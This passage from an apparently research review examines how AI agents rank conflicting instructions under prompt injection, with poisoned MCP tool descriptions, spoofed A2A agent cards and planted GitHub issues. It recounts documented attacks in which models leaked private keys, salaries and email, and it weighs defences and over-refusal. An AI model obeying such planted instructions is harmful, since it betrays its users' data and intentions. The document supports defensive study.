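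The A2A results also need some caution because the completion rates don't fit the stated design. The message-content class has 75 A2A pairs, so a single unfinished pair would lower the completion rate to 98.7%, yet the rate for MiniMax-M3 is 99.7%. Repeated runs could produce that rate, but the stated total of 5,850 runs equals exactly two runs per pair for each model. The same model also ran the agents and judged the less clear-cut outcomes, so the agents and the judge could share errors.

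The harm rates are limited evidence of whether agents put the user's instructions first, because a payment operator that trusts a false approval may just have bad information. The rates measure how often later agents let a participant exceed its authority, and only some of those cases involve an instruction that conflicts with the user's. The researchers also didn't vary the number of steps separately, so the results can't show whether longer tasks give agents more chances to stop an attack or more chances to spread it.

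On the finance tasks with MiniMax-M3, Liu and colleagues also tried a guard that checked whether a message had the authority for its proposed use. It lowered the average ASR from 86.1% to 53.8% and the PTCR from 65.5% to 31.2%. The overall completion rate fell from 99.8% to 95.1%, but only 76.7% of pairs finished under BCS attacks that misstated what an agent could do.

### Lost information and failures of ranking

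An agent can break a user's instruction because the instruction never reached it. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search systems in which an orchestrator hands queries to another model, found that important information is lost between the two unless one of them states it explicitly. An orchestrator may not be told, for example, that its subagent failed to open a page. The orchestrators also tended to distrust their subagents' replies, even when their instructions described the subagent as a specialist in factual questions. One rejected a subagent's correct publication date for a novel, 2016, in favor of its own wrong guess of 2022. An orchestrator that ignores a remote agent's request therefore doesn't prove that it puts its user first, because it may distrust replies in general.

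Delegation can also erase the record of where a message came from. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that a model may refuse text when it arrives as tool content but obey the same text when delegation presents it as a user message.

In the Northair example, suppose the booking agent pays €360, exceeding the user's limit, in 44 of 100 trials. Suppose the logs also show that the orchestrator's message left out the limit in 40 trials, and that the booking agent overspent in 38 of them. In the 60 trials where it had the limit, it overspent in 6, so its own failure rate is 10%, compared with 44% for the whole system. Most of the overspending would come from the orchestrator's incomplete message, and training the booking agent to rank its sources better wouldn't fix that.

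If Northair's agent had falsely written in four of the remaining six cases that the user approved the higher price, the booking agent might have believed a lie rather than preferred a stranger's instruction over the user's. Only the other two would be fairly clear failures to put the user's instructions first. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need a record of each message passed between the agents.

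| Hop | What to log | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| User to orchestrator | The limit in the user's words, and any later change | Whether €360 was over the limit at all |
| Orchestrator to booking agent | The message as sent, and the text and role label that the booking agent's model received | Whether the limit arrived, and whether it arrived as an instruction |
| Northair's agent to booking agent | The reply, its stated sender, role label and position, and any claim of approval | Whether the booking agent met a rival instruction or a false fact |
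| Booking agent to payment tool | The full context just before payment, then the amount paid or the question asked | Whether the limit was still there when the model chose |

The last row matters in long tasks because software often shortens or summarises older text, so a limit that reached the agent intact may be gone by the time the agent pays.

Ordinary protocol logs don't record enough to reliably identify the agent responsible for harm. Liu and colleagues gave a model the logs of harmful runs and had it name the agent responsible. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of named agents that were responsible with the share of responsible agents that the model named. With the protocols' own logs, the average score was 20.0% for A2A, 0% for ANP and 69.0% for BCS. When the records also linked each message to its effect and to the agent that used it, the scores rose to 100%,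 93.9% and 92.6%. Naming the agent is only part of the diagnosis, because the booking agent could overspend whether it ignored the limit or never saw it.

The experiment would also need a control in which Northair's agent states the price without asking for a higher limit. If the booking agent pays €360 just as often in the control, the request had no effect, and the booking agent either overlooked the limit or prioritized finishing the booking over it.

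## Measurements of deployed systems and reported incidents

In most tests so far, researchers assembled the text that the model read. Deployed products can give their models quite different text, and several surveys from 2026 recorded what real hosts, MCP servers and A2A agents supply. The other evidence from outside the laboratory comes from incident reports, although most of the well-known ones describe demonstrations by security companies.

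### What coding agents send to their models

Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. They ran each release in an empty directory with the same one-line prompt and intercepted the request on a local server. In the latest releases, tool definitions (names, descriptions and parameter schemas) made up 77.4% of the request for Claude Code, 72.3% for Alibaba's Qwen Code, 63.2% for OpenCode, 40.5% for OpenAI's Codex and 18.9% for Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Code's system prompt made up 13% of its request.

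These were fresh installations with default settings, so the agents' developers presumably wrote the tool definitions. Many contain rules as well as explanations. In 492 of 493 captured releases of Claude Code, the description of the command-line tool included an instruction to credit Claude as co-author in commit messages. Another tool's description is 19,290 characters long, more than all of the agent's instructions outside the tool list combined, and it allows the model to use the tool only when users explicitly ask for that kind of work.

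A model that treated every tool description as untrusted data would therefore break some of its developer's rules. If the host adds an MCP server's tools to the same list, the model receives third-party descriptions alongside the developer's. The style rules that Harness-IF put in tool descriptions also look less artificial, since a real product uses its descriptions in much the same way.

Role labels in these products do not reliably show who wrote the text. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text under the user role, including 60% and 48%, respectively, of their facts about the session, such as the date or the working directory. Both also sometimes insert assistant-labelled replies that the model did not write. A researcher who identified the user's instructions by their label could attribute text to users that they never typed. If the model ranks developers above users, the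 user label could also give a host's text less weight than its developer intended.

The requests also change between releases. One version of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for searching them, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next day's release restored the definitions. A poisoned description might have given different results in the two releases, even with the same model, because the model might never have read it in the release with the search tool.

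Paixão and colleagues recorded only the first request, before any tool results arrived, so the share taken up by tool definitions probably falls as a session goes on. They also didn't measure which instructions the models followed.

### Tool descriptions and agent cards in public use

In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 tools from 100 open-source MCP servers, chosen by their popularity on GitHub. They sorted the tool descriptions into four levels.

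| What the description contains | Tools | Share | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 1 | 0.05% | 0 tokens |
| The tool's basic function only | 1,210 | 65.19% | 15 tokens |
| Operating constraints, such as what inputs it needs | 515 | 27.75% | 97 tokens |
| Security guidance, such as limits on access | 130 | 7.00% | 264 tokens |

About 35% of the tool descriptions contain more than basic function text. Directions are more common in the parameter descriptions, which include constraints or security guidance for 79% of tools. Length would be a poor sign of poisoning, because descriptions with security guidance are about 18 times as long as basic ones.

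Only 325 of the tools (17.5%) had annotations, so a host set to approve read-only tools automatically would have no label to check for most of the tools.

The survey can't show how often ordinary tool descriptions are written to steer the use of other tools, because its four levels don't separate directions about a tool's own inputs from directions about anything else. That figure would help settle whether a rule such as "run the logging tool before using the calendar" is normal practice or a warning sign.

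Published agent cards are much rarer than MCP tools. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for cards on 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Two annotators independently labelled each card as benign, suspicious or malicious, and agreed on 300 of them (96.8%). Since most cards are benign, even random labels would often agree, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

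κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, which is 83.5% when calculated from the annotators' totals. Kappa is 0.804, so the annotators achieved about 80% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. All ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious.

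After discussing those ten, the annotators agreed that 282 cards were benign (91.0%), 27 were suspicious (8.7%) and one was malicious (0.3%). The malicious card advertises a cryptocurrency agent, and its marketing text has a request in the middle to make the agent the top recommendation for such tools. An orchestrator that obeyed would break a principal's instruction only if its user or developer had asked for a different agent or a neutral comparison.

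Benign cards outnumbered the rest by about ten to one in the survey, whereas A2ASecBench's spoofing test gave the model roughly ten false cards for each genuine one. The test's results are therefore weak evidence of how often an orchestrator would go wrong with the cards now in public use. But the survey covers only cards at the standard address on public domains, not those in private registries. Its annotators also judged only the cards' text, so a dishonest agent with a modest card would count as benign. The researchers built a validator to screen cards, but they didn't test whether any of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards would influence an orchestrator.

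### Approved text and delivered text

An MCP host may show a person a server's tools once, for approval, and then give the model the tools' text at every turn. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, points out that MCP doesn't require the text the person sees to match the text the model receives. The host produces the approval window and the model's context separately, and the window may shorten the text or fail to display part of it. If the server changes a description later, MCP doesn't require the host to ask the person again.

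Rashidi tried eight ways of planting text in a tool's metadata or error messages, using a working test client and server. All eight delivered the text to the model's context, and one hid it completely from the person reviewing the tool. The client never asked for fresh approval, even when the server changed a description after the person had approved it. The results were the same with three independently written server libraries. The experiment did not include a model, so it did not test whether one would obey the planted text. A commercial host might also run more checks than the test client did.

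This gap further weakens the argument that a tool description has the authority of the person who connected the server, because a user who approved a one-line summary hasn't approved the rest of the description.

### Invariant Labs' demonstrations

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) described two staged attacks on the coding application Cursor. In the first, a tool supposedly added two numbers, but its description also contained instructions to read a settings file and a private key and pass their contents along in a spare input field. The model followed them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see that it contained the key. The model could follow these instructions and still give the user the sum, so the attack doesn't show whether it would put the user's instructions above the tool's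 text if the two conflicted.

The second attack closely resembles the case of Ana's email. Cursor was connected to a trusted mail server and a malicious server. The malicious server's description of an unrelated tool contained an instruction to send all email to the attacker's address. The agent followed this instruction even when the user had explicitly named a different recipient. The attack worked without anyone calling the malicious tool, and the agent showed the changed address only in the mail tool's inputs.

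Here a third party's text did prevail over an explicit instruction from the user. The reason is less clear, because the description also falsely claimed that the mail system would find the real recipient in the body of the email. If the model accepted this explanation, it may have sent the email as a way of reaching the right person. Invariant Labs doesn't report the number of trials or any test without the explanation. MCPTox's attacks on input values work similarly and often succeeded, which suggests that the result wasn't a fluke for models of that period.

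Invariant Labs recommends that hosts store a fingerprint of each tool description and check it before use. This would catch a description that changed after approval, but not one that had hidden text from the start.

Invariant Labs' next case, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025), involved a server that was not malicious. A Claude Desktop user had connected GitHub's official MCP server to an account with public and private repositories. The researchers posted an issue containing planted instructions on a public repository, as anyone could. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the model read the planted one, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The leaked details included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move abroad. The researchers had set up the account for the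 demonstration, so no real user lost data.

The model clearly acted on a stranger's text in a tool result. Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, models should not treat such text as a command. But the model could read the issues and publish the salary in the same session, and the user hadn't forbidden publication. This would count as ranking the stranger above the user only under a wide definition of conflict, such as Kariyappa and Suh's. Issues are also an awkward test case because people use them to request changes to a project, so a user who sets an agent to work on them wants it to act on some strangers' requests.

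The leak was possible because the agent could read the private repositories, although the task needed only the public one, and because tool calls can run without the user's confirmation. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users allow all calls and stop watching. It adds that GitHub couldn't have fixed the problem by changing its server, since the server's code worked as intended.

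### The Postmark package

The malicious package postmark-mcp is probably the best-known attack on real MCP users, and it didn't involve the model's judgment. The package let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, a mail delivery service. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that the package had begun sending copies of all its outgoing email to an outside server. It had worked properly for 15 versions before the developer added one line of code in version 1.0.16. A malware record from OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, gives the same version and method.

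Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and hadn't yet published its own MCP server on npm, the site that distributed this one. About 1,500 people or systems downloaded the package each week. Koi guesses that a fifth of them actively used it and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the outside server, but it based those figures on assumptions about use, not a count of stolen messages.

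The recipient of the copies was set in the server's code, where the model couldn't see it. No tool description contained a request for copies, unlike in the invented case of Ana's email. When the model called the tool to send an email, the tool reported success and a copy went out unseen, so just as much would have leaked even if the model had followed its user's instructions perfectly.

Koi's report partly blurs this distinction. It explains that the assistant can't detect the extra recipient, but also describes assistants as doing whatever a tool tells them, including copying emails to a stranger, which fits tool poisoning rather than this package. The Hacker News (2026) separates the two more carefully, calling the Postmark case a "related supply-chain failure" in a report on an attack pattern against MCP tools that Microsoft (2026) had described in June 2026. Both attacks depend on people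 installing a third party's server, but checking the server's descriptions would not have exposed the Postmark attack.

### Google's ADK repository

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a Pillar Security report, describes how one AI agent could trigger another in the code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). The first agent sorted proposed code changes and read whatever strangers wrote in them. The second had wider powers and started only when a trusted project member posted a comment. But the first agent posted comments from a trusted member's account, so a stranger who got it to write the right comment could start the second.

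Lisichkin tested this in a replica of the project. The first agent's model initially ignored the planted text. It complied once the text presented the comment as a routine step that fitted the project's guidelines, which its system prompt told it to follow. This suggests that the model was trying to obey its developer but misjudged what the developer wanted. Its resistance to the earlier wording also supports this interpretation, though a few attempts with different wordings are weak evidence.

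The second agent had even less reason for suspicion, because the request came from an account that its developers had told the system to trust. In Liu and colleagues' terms for messages between agents, the comment was valid but the action wasn't allowed. Neither agent clearly put a stranger's instruction above its principals'. The developers had given the first agent an identity with too much authority, and the second agent had access to more tools than its job required.

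A few days after the first discovery, Google added another pair of agents with a similar weakness. This time the privileged agent also had a faulty command filter and could reach powerful credentials. Once the first agent had passed on the request, much of the damage would therefore have come from ordinary software flaws and excess permissions.

The two pairs of agents communicated through GitHub comments, not A2A, but the same problem could arise wherever a remote agent accepts tasks based on the sender's identity. Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The weakness was in a live repository, but Lisichkin demonstrated the full attack only in the replica. Other people had already got the live agent to post a harmless test phrase, so it had followed at least one stranger's text.

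Google declined to pay a reward for the first report because a person would still have had to accept the malicious change, but it strengthened the repository's protections. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, notes that Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws.

Three months earlier, *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) had reported a separate weakness in the Gemini CLI repository, where a stranger's public issue could have led to control over the software that Google distributes. The flaw received the highest possible severity score of 10, but the report attributes that score to a bypass in the Gemini CLI program itself, so the score doesn't measure how readily the model obeyed the issue.

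### What the reports can't measure

The four main cases depended on the model to different degrees.

| Case | If the model had ignored the outside text | If the agent had narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Email diverted in Cursor | The email reaches the person the user named | A list of approved recipients could block the email |
| GitHub's MCP server | No leak | No leak if the agent can read only the public repository |
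| Postmark package | Emails still leak | Emails still leak as long as the agent can send any |
| ADK repository | The second agent never starts | The comment appears but starts nothing |

Even when an incident depended on the model's response, a report of one successful attack doesn't show how often models obey planted instructions. Calculating that rate also requires the number of times models read such instructions, including the times they didn't obey. Suppose 20 companies report that an agent leaked data after reading a planted instruction. The same 20 reports could come from a year in which agents read 40 such instructions and obeyed half of them, or from one in which they read two million and almost never obeyed.

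Security companies also have little reason to announce an attack that a model ignored. The early failures in the ADK case are known only because Lisichkin mentioned them. But successful attacks through text may be harder to notice than malicious code. Koi's software flagged a change in the package's behavior, whereas the only trace of the diverted email in Cursor was an ordinary call to a trusted tool. Reported incidents may therefore overstate how often models obey planted text once they read it, and understate how many such attacks succeed.

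Public lists of software vulnerabilities don't supply the missing figures either, because they count flaws in code rather than decisions by models. Shi and colleagues found 53 known vulnerabilities in open-source MCP servers, and 81% of these flaws let untrusted input reach a sensitive operation, such as a system command. A planted instruction could exploit some of them, but they are flaws in honest servers. The lists might not include servers written to be malicious.

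None of the demonstrations has a control case. This hardly matters for the GitHub leak, since a model would be unlikely to publish its user's salary after reading a harmless issue. It matters more for the first ADK agent, because posting comments was part of its normal job. The researchers also did not report sending the same request from the user, which would have shown whether the model gave any weight to where the request came from.

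The companies that run hosts could supply some of these figures, because they can record what their models read and did. A company could count the sessions in which a tool result contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's, then calculate how often the model followed the tool result's instruction. This rate would partly reflect the attacks of that period, because attackers choose their targets and wording. A fall in the rate could mean that models had improved or that attackers had become less skilled.

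## Experiments that try to make models favour their principals

Developers have tried to make models obey planted instructions less often by retraining them, changing how hosts present outside text, checking where the text came from and limiting what agents can do. The simplest way to resist attacks would be to ignore all tool text. A model that did this would never send Ana's email to the archive address. But it would also get the date format in the mail tool's "send later" field wrong, because only the tool's description gives the format, and it couldn't use an error report to correct a failed call.

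Suppose a researcher gives three invented models 100 trials with a planted change of recipient and 100 ordinary trials in which the task depends on the date format.

| How the model treats tool text | Trials in which it writes to the archive | Trials in which it gets the date right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores all of it | 0 | 5 |
| Obeys all of it | 95 | 98 |
| Follows directions on format but not on the recipient | 4 | 96 |

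A benchmark that reported only the attack trials would rank the useless model first. Adding ordinary tasks wouldn't reveal the problem unless those tasks depended on the tool's directions.

### Training on conflicting instructions

OpenAI first trained a model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on the instruction hierarchy in 2024. According to The Decoder, that version had three levels of priority and used language models to judge the answers. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's newer training dataset, which has four levels (system, developer, user and tool) and uses short Python programs to judge the answers.

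They define the hierarchy through sets of acceptable responses. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be all possible responses, and let *C*<sub>i</sub> be the responses that satisfy the *i*-th role, counting down from the system. Then

*B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>i</sub> if that intersection isn't empty, and *B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub> otherwise.

Under this rule, each role can narrow the choices left by the roles above it, but the model ignores a role that would leave no choices. If the user wants one email to go to Ana and a tool result contains an instruction to send it to the archive instead, no action satisfies both, so the model ignores the tool result's instruction. Read literally, though, the rule would have the model follow an instruction to send the archive a copy as well, which the Model Spec would not allow.

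Each training task has a higher-priority message, a blank for a lower-priority one, and a program that checks the answer. For example, the system message might forbid the model to reveal a PIN, and the program would search the reply for that number. A second model, without safety guardrails, writes an attack to fill the blank. It tries the attack on the model in training and uses the result to revise it, within a fixed budget. The model in training then answers the final version several times and receives a reward for each answer that passes. Guo and colleagues kept the underlying tasks easy so that a failure would reflect poor ranking of the messages rather than a lack of skill.

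A model could earn many of these rewards by refusing every request that mentions a password. The dataset therefore includes harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

| Measure | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
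| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The training made the model considerably more resistant to people who could keep revising their attacks and had a cash bounty for succeeding. It lowered the model's performance slightly on science questions and somewhat more in chat. The perfect score on the internal test is less impressive than it looks because the attacks in that test were fixed. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model specifically against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout its training.

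Repeating the training without the harmless requests produced a worse model, although measuring only robustness would have made it look better. Average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

These results have limited bearing on tool descriptions. Most of the tests put a system or developer message in conflict with a user's message, and only the two prompt-injection tests involve tool output. Guo and colleagues' summary of the original hierarchy also lists tool definitions among the contents of the system message. If a host puts an MCP server's descriptions there, training a model to obey system messages might make it more likely to follow a poisoned description. GPT-5's results in MSB are consistent with this. It followed about half of the instructions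 in tool descriptions but almost none of those in tool results that posed as the user.

Other researchers generate training conflicts without an attacker. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions. An invented example is one instruction to put a sentence in capitals and another to reverse its words. Running a program for each instruction produces a right and a wrong answer, and the model learns to prefer the right one. This method makes clean conflicts easy to produce, but the training set covers only system and user messages.

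### Monitoring a trained model

A trained model may be able to identify which instruction ranks higher and still fail to follow it late in a long conversation. Kariyappa and Suh told the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, then had the user ask for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange came between the two instructions, but never when eight did. Yet when asked directly whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it was almost always right.

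They also inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between conflicting instructions from an existing benchmark, and used reasoning traces to diagnose the failures. With no exchanges inserted, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B mostly identified both instructions on rule-following tasks but resolved the conflict wrongly. With more exchanges, it increasingly failed to mention the system's rule. More training on which source outranks which might do little to fix that omission. The experiment used ordinary chat as filler, but agents that use MCP could have the same problem because tool results pile up between the user's request and the final action.

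Kariyappa and Suh tested two fixes that need no training. In the first, a parallel run of the same model checks whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If it does, the host discards the answer in progress, adds a warning and starts again. In the second, the model drafts an answer, checks the draft for violations and rewrites it if necessary. The first fix increased the median response time on harmless requests by 17% and the second by 48%. Neither reduced ordinary performance much.

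The draft review worked best on rule-following tasks, where it cut violations by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Attackers who could revise their wording succeeded more often. Against these attackers, the input check cut successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45%, and the draft review cut them by 30%. The input check had detected the conflict in almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so the model usually failed after receiving the warning. The draft review more often failed by approving a bad draft.

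A fixed reminder of the hierarchy was less reliable under these attacks. It helped Gemma, made almost no difference to GPT-5.3 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more vulnerable. The effect of such text seems to depend heavily on the model, as it did with IH-Benchmark's warnings about tool outputs.

The main tests were all conflicts between a system message and a user. Kariyappa and Suh also tried AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in tool outputs, where both repairs lowered the attack success rate against Gemma from 3.69% to zero without loss of usefulness. This is encouraging, but the rate was already low. The input check would probably find a poisoned tool description harder to catch, because the description enters the context before the user's request, so it isn't the latest message, and it may sit in the system prompt, in which case it isn't a lower-ranked message either.

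### What developers report for recent models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) summarises the results OpenAI added in August 2026 for its three GPT-5.6 models. The strongest model, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of attacks in which the user tried to override higher-ranked instructions. Attacks in material supplied through a tool, such as a web page or an email, succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

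A low average can still leave a determined attacker with good odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 3.77%, twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 54% of the time.

Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that real attack attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Independent attempts with a 17.8% success rate would almost always have succeeded at least once by then, so the model must have resisted some attacks much more consistently than others. The safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted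 coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so a single number can't summarise even one developer's results for one model.

Later Claude models did better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports that in coding tests with 200 attempts per scenario, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released a newer model in the Fable line, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026.

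None of these figures is specifically for poisoned tool descriptions or agent cards. OpenAI's indirect attacks concern content that tools return, and Anthropic gives separate figures for coding and screen use, but not for different kinds of tool text. Shaikh and Montaruli's outside tests, most of which used tool descriptions, gave similarly low rates for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so these two models are less likely to have a large weakness to tool descriptions that the developers' figures miss. The outside tests didn't include agent cards, so they provide no such evidence about them.

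### Presenting text as a tool result

A host's developer can't retrain the model but can choose how to label outside text. Under OpenAI's rules, tool results have no authority, so it seems sensible to present all untrusted text as a tool result, even if the model never called a tool. The host would write a mock tool call into the conversation and present the text as its output.

Researchers tried this in 2026 with seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models judged other models' answers by marking a maths solution right or wrong, scoring a reply from 1 to 10, or picking the better of two replies. The attacker controlled an answer and tried to get a favourable verdict, using a model that had seven rounds to improve the text. The researchers ran 18 of these searches for each way of presenting the answer.

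Wrapping the answer in a mock tool call didn't reliably help any model, and on the maths task it usually made attacks more successful. With GPT-5.4, a strong attack (one at the 75th percentile of the searches) succeeded 97% of the time against the wrapped answer. The rate was 0% when the answer stayed in the user's message and the system prompt warned that it might be manipulative. With both the wrapping and a warning, the rate was 86%, so the mock call seems to have undone most of the warning's benefit.

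The successful attacks often claimed that something had already checked the answer and found it correct, which may explain the result. A tool label is supposed to reduce an instruction's authority, but models have good reason to believe what tools report, since a calculator or a search engine is usually right. The label could therefore make a model less likely to follow an order but more likely to believe a false claim. Presenting a remote agent's replies as tool results might have the same effect on how the model treats that agent's requests and false claims.

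Wrapping left ordinary grading mostly unchanged, so it reduced usefulness very little. It may not have the same effect on models that reason before answering. When the researchers replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with moderate reasoning, wrapping no longer seemed to make them more successful, although 27% of attacks on the wrapped answer still worked.

### Signatures and card screening

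A signature is stronger evidence of a text's source than a role label. A2A lets a provider sign its agent card with a private key. The host checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the card since it was signed. If the host can also link the key to its owner, a valid signature proves who published that exact text. A signature on an MCP server's tool manifest, the file that lists and describes its tools, would prove the same.

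In the flight example, this would expose a copy of Northair's card with an attacker's address in it. It would also catch an attacker who took over Northair's website and replaced the card, as long as the signing key was stored elsewhere. But a rival could validly sign its own card containing an instruction to give it every booking. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues make the general point that signed cards may still contain false claims or instructions meant to sway an orchestrator. A signature wouldn't have stopped the Postmark package either if the developer who added the harmful line had also signed the new version.

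Their validator, SECCARD, therefore examines a card's contents. It first checks that the card has the fields A2A requires. It then uses fixed rules to look for signs such as invisible characters, suspicious addresses, superlatives and skills that don't match the agent's purpose. Finally, a separate model reads the card and labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. That model has no tools or memory, so an instruction that fools it can only make it return the wrong label.

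Guirao Aguilera and colleagues added attacks to real cards. The best model detected 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged one of only 60 unaltered cards (1.7%). On a second set of cards, written entirely by a model, nine models detected between 25.8% and 92.3% of the attacks.

The public cards from their survey show the drawbacks better. In the table, "bad" cards are those the annotators judged suspicious or malicious.

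| Model | Of the 28 bad cards, flagged | Of the 282 benign cards, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 |

An orchestrator that relied on Claude Haiku 4.5 would avoid every bad card but lose access to almost half of the honest agents. This is a milder form of the problem with a model that ignores all tool text.

The screening model also reads only the first 6 kilobytes of a card's main fields. More than 95% of the public cards fit within that limit, but an attacker could pad a card to put the instruction past it. This might not work, because the fixed rules flag unusually long descriptions. More fundamentally, SECCARD judges a card without seeing the user's request. It can recognise an instruction to choose the rival airline, but it can't tell whether the user has already chosen Northair.

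### Tracing an action to the text behind it

Another approach is to wait until the model proposes an action and then find the text that prompted it. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AttnLocate, a system that does this using the model's attention weights, the numbers that govern how much each part of the context contributes to each word the model writes. These weights are noisy, so the researchers trained a small network to recognise the pattern that appears when a passage has guided a tool call rather than merely been present in the context.

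Once the network has found such a passage τ, the system looks up who supplied it and how much authority that party has. It blocks the action *y* if

Π(ρ(τ)) < *R*<sub>*y*</sub>

where ρ(τ) is the supplier, Π gives the supplier's authority and *R*<sub>*y*</sub> is the authority that the action requires. If the mail tool was about to write to the archive, for example, the network might point to one sentence in another server's tool description, and the host would conclude that this server had no right to choose recipients.

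Gao and colleagues tested AttnLocate on MCPTox's poisoned descriptions and InjecAgent's poisoned tool results, using ten combinations of model and reasoning setting. It caught 93.4% of successful attacks and raised a false alarm in 6.7% of other runs. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning, it caught 92.7% with 5.6% false alarms. LLM Guard, a tool that scans text for signs of an attack, caught 51.3% with 37.4% false alarms on the same model and setting.

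A false-alarm rate of 6.7% could disrupt long tasks. If it applied independently to each tool call in ordinary use, a task with 20 calls would have about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. Detection also weakened as the context grew, from 97.2% with up to 256 tokens (pieces of words) to 85.7% with more than 2,048, and many real contexts are far longer. The system needs access to the model's internal workings, so a host that rents a model over the internet can't use it unless the provider builds it in. Because the attacks came from existing benchmarks, the results don't show how well the system would detect text written to disguise its influence.

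Unlike the other remedies, tracing separates the question of what guided the model from the question of what should have guided it, so Gao and colleagues could change the authority policy without retraining the network. They tried a policy that authorised only the system and the user, one that added directions from tools, and one that added tool results as well. Detection stayed above 90% under all three. The second policy presumably covers only some of a tool's directions, since authorising all of them would also authorise the attacks in MCPTox. A host would still have to decide which directions to authorise, and the published rules leave that dispute over tool descriptions open.

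### Limiting what the agent can do

Many security specialists think it is a mistake to rely on the model's ranking of instructions at all. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Johann Rehberger, who tested that model soon after OpenAI introduced hierarchy training and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary". Rehberger advised against depending on them alone to protect data or control sensitive tools. A security boundary has to hold every time, but a model that learned its ranking from examples follows it only with high probability, and an attacker can keep trying.

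OpenAI now takes a similar view, even though it also trains its models to resist attacks. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends designing systems to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, because current attacks resemble the manipulation of people, which filters usually miss. Spotting such a message is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. In one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email that read like routine office correspondence got ChatGPT to send out an employee's details in half of the tests. Similarly, the guardrail in A2ASecBench had trouble detecting flooding requests that looked like ordinary hotel searches.

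Defenders can look for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the model, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. ChatGPT has a safeguard that checks whether the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the assistant try something else. The check doesn't depend on why the assistant was going to send the information.

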